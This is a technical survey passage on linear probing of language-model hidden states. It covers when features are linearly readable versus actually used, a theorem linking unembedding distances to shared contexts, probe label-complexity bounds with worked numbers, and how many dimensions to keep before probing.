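A linear probe can read some features from points arranged on a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle in two dimensions, a straight line can separate any one day from the others, so a probe with one score per day can identify the day. A line can also separate the weekend from the weekdays, because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent, but no line can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Nested shells are harder for a linear probe, because a flat boundary can't separate an inner shell from one that surrounds it.

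Whether a feature is linear can also depend on how the researcher defines it. In a model trained on Othello games, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at predicting whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move. Given whose turn it is, either label determines the other. But a black piece belongs to the current player on Black's turns and to the opponent on White's, so colour depends on ownership and turn in a way that no weighted sum of the two can capture.

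A probe that succeeds on familiar texts may fail on new combinations of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures for both linear probes and sparse autoencoders.

### Readable is not the same as used

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two properties that researchers often treat as equivalent. A feature has a linear representation if adding or removing it moves the hidden state along a fixed direction. It is linearly accessible if a linear probe can read it. For example, suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the hidden state is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. All three have linear representations. But the hidden state is (1, 1) both when only the third feature is present and when only the first two are, so no probe can always detect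 the third.

A linear probe may recover a feature that the model doesn't use, so Lee and colleagues propose that researchers who claim a feature is linearly represented should specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether they mean that the feature has formed or that the model uses it. A feature has formed if a linear probe predicts it with an error below a stated limit. The model uses it if changing the feature in the hidden state changes the output accordingly.

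By this standard, Merullo and colleagues tested use, since they checked whether their edits changed the model's answer. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested use, by adding the difference between the average true and false hidden states at layer 11 of LLaMA3-8B. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Jiang and colleagues' direction cosines and Saurez and colleagues' classifications are evidence only of formation. Wang and colleagues' Concept Energy falls in between, because it measures the loss gradient along a probe's directions without changing the feature.

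Circuit sharing is one way a feature can form without the model using it. If the weights that compute a feature near the end of a review also run at the beginning, a probe may find the feature at the beginning even if no later computation uses it.

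## 2026: how many labels a probe needs and how large the representation should be

Most of the theorems so far prove that good probe weights exist but don't show that a researcher can find them from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues bounded the number of labels, but for a model that reconstructs part of its input by least squares. Wang gives a bound for a softmax language model with a linear probe on its final hidden state. This bound depends on a result about the geometry of the unembedding vectors.

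### Words that occur in similar contexts

For each token v, let P_v be the distribution of the contexts in which v is the next token. The Hellinger distance H between the distributions of two tokens v and w is given by

H(P_v, P_w)² = 1 − Σ_x √(P_v(x) P_w(x)).

The Hellinger distance H between two tokens is 0 if they have the same distribution of contexts and 1 if they never share a context. Suppose there are only two contexts, a favourable review and a hostile one. If 80% of the occurrences of "good" follow the favourable review and 80% of those of "boring" follow the hostile one, the sum is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so H² is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and H is about 0.45. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2015) used this distance to compare words by counts of their neighbouring words.

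A language model learns to predict tokens from contexts, not contexts from tokens. But Bayes' rule connects the two:

P_v(x) = p(v|x) p(x) / p(v).

A model's token probabilities therefore imply a distribution of contexts for each token. Wang defines the pretraining gap ε as the pretraining loss minus the entropy. This gap equals the error in the tokens' overall frequencies plus the sum, over all tokens v, of p(v) times the KL divergence between v's true and implied context distributions. None of these terms can be negative, so the divergence for any token v is at most ε/p(v).

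In a softmax model, the implied context distribution of v is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(v)) times a factor that is the same for every token. The distributions of two tokens therefore differ only because their unembedding vectors differ. If d is the distance between those vectors, Theorem 1 states that

√(1 − exp(−b²d²/8)) − e ≤ H(P_v, P_w) ≤ √(1 − exp(−B²d²/8)) + e,

where e = √(ε / min(p(v), p(w))).

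Roughly, b² and B² are the smallest and largest variances of the hidden state across a token's contexts, in directions along which unembedding vectors differ. If ε is zero and b is positive, two tokens have the same unembedding vector exactly when they occur in the same contexts.

The error e grows quickly as tokens get rarer. With an ε of 0.0001, it is 0.1 for a token that makes up 1% of the text, but 3.2 for one that occurs once in 100,000 tokens. Since H is never more than 1, an error of 3.2 means the theorem gives no information about the rarer token.

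The bounds also depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the hidden states in one direction and shrinking the unembedding vectors to compensate leaves every token probability unchanged, but it can push b and B further apart and loosen the bounds. Wang argues that an architecture that applies the same block of layers repeatedly favours coordinates without extreme stretching.

### From similar contexts to a linear score

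The probe in Wang's theorem predicts the class of the next token, such as place, person or other, from the hidden state before that token. The proof first gives each token v a preference score for each class k:

s_k(v) = max(P(class k | v) − τ, 0) / (1 − τ),

where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The preferred tokens of a class are those with a positive score. With τ = 0.9, if "Qatar" names a place 98% of the time, its score for that class is 0.8. If "Jordan" names a place 70% of the time and a person otherwise, it has a score of zero for both.

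The evidence for a class is the sum of its preference scores, weighted by the true token probabilities:

S_k(x) = Σ_v s_k(v) p\*(v|x).

This is linear in the token probabilities, like the score in a natural task. The probe, however, reads the hidden state, where a rule based on sums of token probabilities generally has a curved boundary. Wang's argument is that this curve is nearly straight if words that favour the same class have similar unembedding vectors:

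1. Replace the true token probabilities in S_k with the model's. The softmax denominator is the same for every class, so comparing classes only requires comparing the sums Σ_v s_k(v) exp(f(x)·g(v)).
2. Assume contextual coherence. Given that they belong to class k, any two of its preferred tokens have context distributions within a Hellinger distance g_w of each other. Their overall context distributions then satisfy H² ≤ 1 − τ + τg_w².
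3. By Theorem 1, the unembedding vectors of the class's preferred tokens all lie within some distance D of each other.
4. If these vectors were identical, the sum would be a single exponential, and its logarithm would be exactly linear in f(x). In general, the logarithm exceeds a linear function by between 0 and D²B²/2, where B now also limits the length of the hidden state.

The linear function's weight vector is the average of the unembedding vectors of the class's preferred tokens, weighted by their preference scores. Its offset is the logarithm of the sum of those scores.

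For two tokens with equal scores and logits a and b, the logarithm of e^a + e^b is (a + b)/2 + log 2 plus a correction, log cosh((a − b)/2). The correction is 0.02 when the logits differ by 0.4, but it is 1.3 when they differ by 4, and a linear score that ignores it can then be badly wrong.

### The excess-risk bound

Wang trains the probe on n labelled examples with a ridge penalty, which is the sum of the squared weights and offsets divided by n. Theorem 6 bounds its excess risk over the Bayes rule. With probability at least 1 − e^−γ, once n is at least some n₀, the excess risk is at most

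C [ (C₁ + C₂γ)/n + 2ε/ρ₀ + D⁴B⁴/16 + C₃δ ]^((β+1)/(β+2)).

Only the first term in the brackets is estimation error, and it falls in proportion to 1/n. The other three make up the representation error and stay the same however many labels the researcher collects:

- 2ε/ρ₀ comes from errors in the model's token probabilities. The total evidence for all classes must be at least ρ₀ in every context.
- D⁴B⁴/16 comes from treating the log of the evidence as linear.
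- C₃δ comes from any mismatch between the evidence and the true class probabilities. For example, if the evidence gives two classes shares of 0.8 and 0.2 but their true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, δ is 0.125.

The exponent depends on how many contexts are borderline. The theorem assumes that the probabilities of the two most probable classes are within t of each other in at most a fraction C₀t^β of contexts. If β is 1, the exponent is 2/3, so without representation error, eight times as many labels would cut the bound to a quarter.

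Suppose β and C₀ are both 1, which makes C about 12.7. If the representation terms add up to 0.001 and the estimation term is 0.007, the bound is 0.51. Ten times as many labels lower it to 0.18. Even with unlimited labels, the representation terms keep the bound at 0.127, which allows 12.7 percentage points of excess error.

The theorem assumes that the task's contexts have the same distribution as the pretraining contexts and that the evidence is at least ρ₀ everywhere. It therefore suits a task that labels every token, such as part-of-speech tagging, better than one about film reviews.

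### What the conditions require

The theorem requires √(1 − τ + τg_w²) + √(ε/p_min) to be less than 1, where p_min is the frequency of the rarest token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, p_min is at most 0.00002. Even if τ is 0.99 and g_w is zero, ε must be below about 0.000016 nats.

The linearity term can also make the bound uninformative. Suppose the unembedding vectors of a class's preferred tokens differ along r perpendicular directions. Because no hidden state is longer than B, the variance of the hidden states is at most B²/r in at least one of these directions, so b² is at most B²/r. With perfect token prediction and a g_w of zero, the linearity term is then at least 4r² log(τ)². If τ is 0.99 and β and C₀ are the same as before, the term is at least 0.0004 for one direction, and the bound on the excess risk is at least 0.07. For ten directions, the term is at least 0.04 and the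 bound is at least 1.5, which is uninformative. A sharper calculation in step 4 would divide the term by 16, but the bound would still be uninformative for 100 directions.

The minimum number of labels, n₀, is far more than anyone could collect. It grows exponentially with the size of the best weights, because the logistic loss is nearly flat where a probe is confident. For two classes, a 768-dimensional hidden state and 95% confidence, n₀ is about 190 billion even with the most favourable values of the other constants, which correspond to a probe that never gives either class a probability above 62%.

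Real probes need far fewer labels than this, so the 1/n rate is more useful than the constants. They can still need more than a few hundred. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained probes on 5,376-dimensional activations, and a control probe's score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852.

### A simulation with 48 tokens

Wang tested the theory on an artificial language with 48 tokens in 16 semantic groups of three. Tokens in the same group occurred in the same contexts but with different frequencies. The next token depended on the previous three, so Wang could calculate every true probability exactly. Small transformers with 16-dimensional hidden states learned next-token prediction from 500,000 examples, without any information about the groups.

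In the main example, the rank correlation between the embedding distance and the contextual dissimilarity H² was 0.79 across the 120 pairs of groups, and it was higher for models with a smaller ε. This agreement is stronger than the theorem guarantees. The model's ε was about 0.12, so the error e for the rarest token was at least 2.4, which made the bounds for that token uninformative.

Wang then combined the 16 semantic groups into four communities and trained probes to predict the next token's community from 50, 200 or 1,000 labels. More labels reduced the excess risk. Probes generally did best on the ideal hidden states for the trained output layer, which Wang could calculate from the true probabilities. These results fit the division into estimation and representation error, but they don't test the size of the bound, because n₀ would be over a billion here.

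### How many dimensions to keep

Wang takes the size of the hidden state as given, but a researcher can reduce it before training a probe. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, calculate when this helps in a simple model. The inputs are p-dimensional Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is λ. "Pretraining" is principal component analysis on n_u unlabelled inputs, which keeps the m directions of greatest variance. The probe is a least-squares regression on n_l labelled inputs, whose labels are w·x plus noise of variance σ².

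They derive the exact error in the limit where p, n_u and n_l grow in proportion. With unlimited unlabelled data, the same spike in both datasets and m below n_l, the mean squared error on new inputs is

[σ² + ‖w‖²(1 − r²)(1 − m/p)] / (1 − m/n_l),

where r is the cosine of the angle between w and the spike. The numerator adds the label noise to the part of the rule that lies in the discarded directions. Keeping more directions makes the numerator smaller. But it also makes the denominator smaller, because the probe has to estimate more weights from the same labels. As m approaches n_l, the error becomes arbitrarily large. Beyond that point the probe fits the training labels exactly, and the error on new inputs can fall again.

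For example, let p be 1,000, λ 10, ‖w‖² 1, r² 0.8 and σ² 0.25. The formulas give these errors:

| Labelled examples | Keep 1 direction | Keep 250 | Keep all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2,250 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Keeping the full representation is best only with more than 2,250 labels. In general, the threshold is p(1 + σ²/(‖w‖²(1 − r²))), so compression stays useful up to a larger number of labels when the labels are noisier or the rule lies closer to the spike.

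Compression also requires enough unlabelled data to find the spike. If n_u is below p/(λ − 1)², the leading principal component contains no information about the spike in this limit. For a weak spike with λ = 1.5 and p = 1,000, this threshold is 4,000 unlabelled inputs. Keeping nearly all the directions is therefore better when labelled and unlabelled data are both scarce.

Njaradi and colleagues found similar patterns in autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Linear autoencoders matched the theory closely, while nonlinear ones departed from it when pretraining data was scarce. They also trained sentiment probes on the leading principal components of the final hidden states of Pythia language models. With 2,000 labels, models trained for longer benefited from stronger compression. With many more labels, accuracy kept rising with m. The best m was also large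 with only about 100 labels, which they attribute to weak alignment between sentiment and the leading components.

Tests on nine language-understanding datasets and two model sizes gave broadly similar results, and adding errors to the training labels lowered the best m, as predicted. Choosing m also gave results at least as good as using the full hidden state, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers chose m by validation accuracy from options that included the full hidden state.

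The setting differs greatly from a language model because it has no tokens or softmax, and its "pretraining" only selects directions in the input. In this setting, more unlabelled data improves the estimate of a fixed set of directions, whereas more training changes what a transformer computes. The Pythia experiments use training steps in place of n_u, so they can't separate these effects. They also shrink an existing hidden state, which doesn't show how wide to make a model before training it.

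A model that has to serve many tasks may need directions that any one probe would do better without. But it doesn't need a separate dimension for each feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Checking the assumptions on a real model

For a given task, a researcher can measure the variance of the hidden states in each direction and choose m by cross-validation, without relying on the spike model. Some of Wang's quantities can also be measured, and token frequencies and hidden-state lengths require only text and the model. With labelled tokens, a researcher can estimate each class's preferred tokens and then calculate D from their unembedding vectors. A more direct test would compare the log of the model's evidence with the best linear function of the hidden state. Wang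 leaves tests on large pretrained models to future work.

We can't measure ε or δ for natural text because they depend on the true token and class probabilities. Contextual coherence is just as hard to measure directly, since long contexts almost never repeat, and there is reason to doubt that it holds. For example, "Paris" and "Rome" both name places, but the preceding text often makes clear which one comes next. If the two are equally common overall and the context always makes one nine times as probable as the other, H² is 0.4. Even with τ = 0.99 and perfect token prediction, the linearity term is then at least 1.1, so the bound is uninformative, though a probe for place names could still work well.
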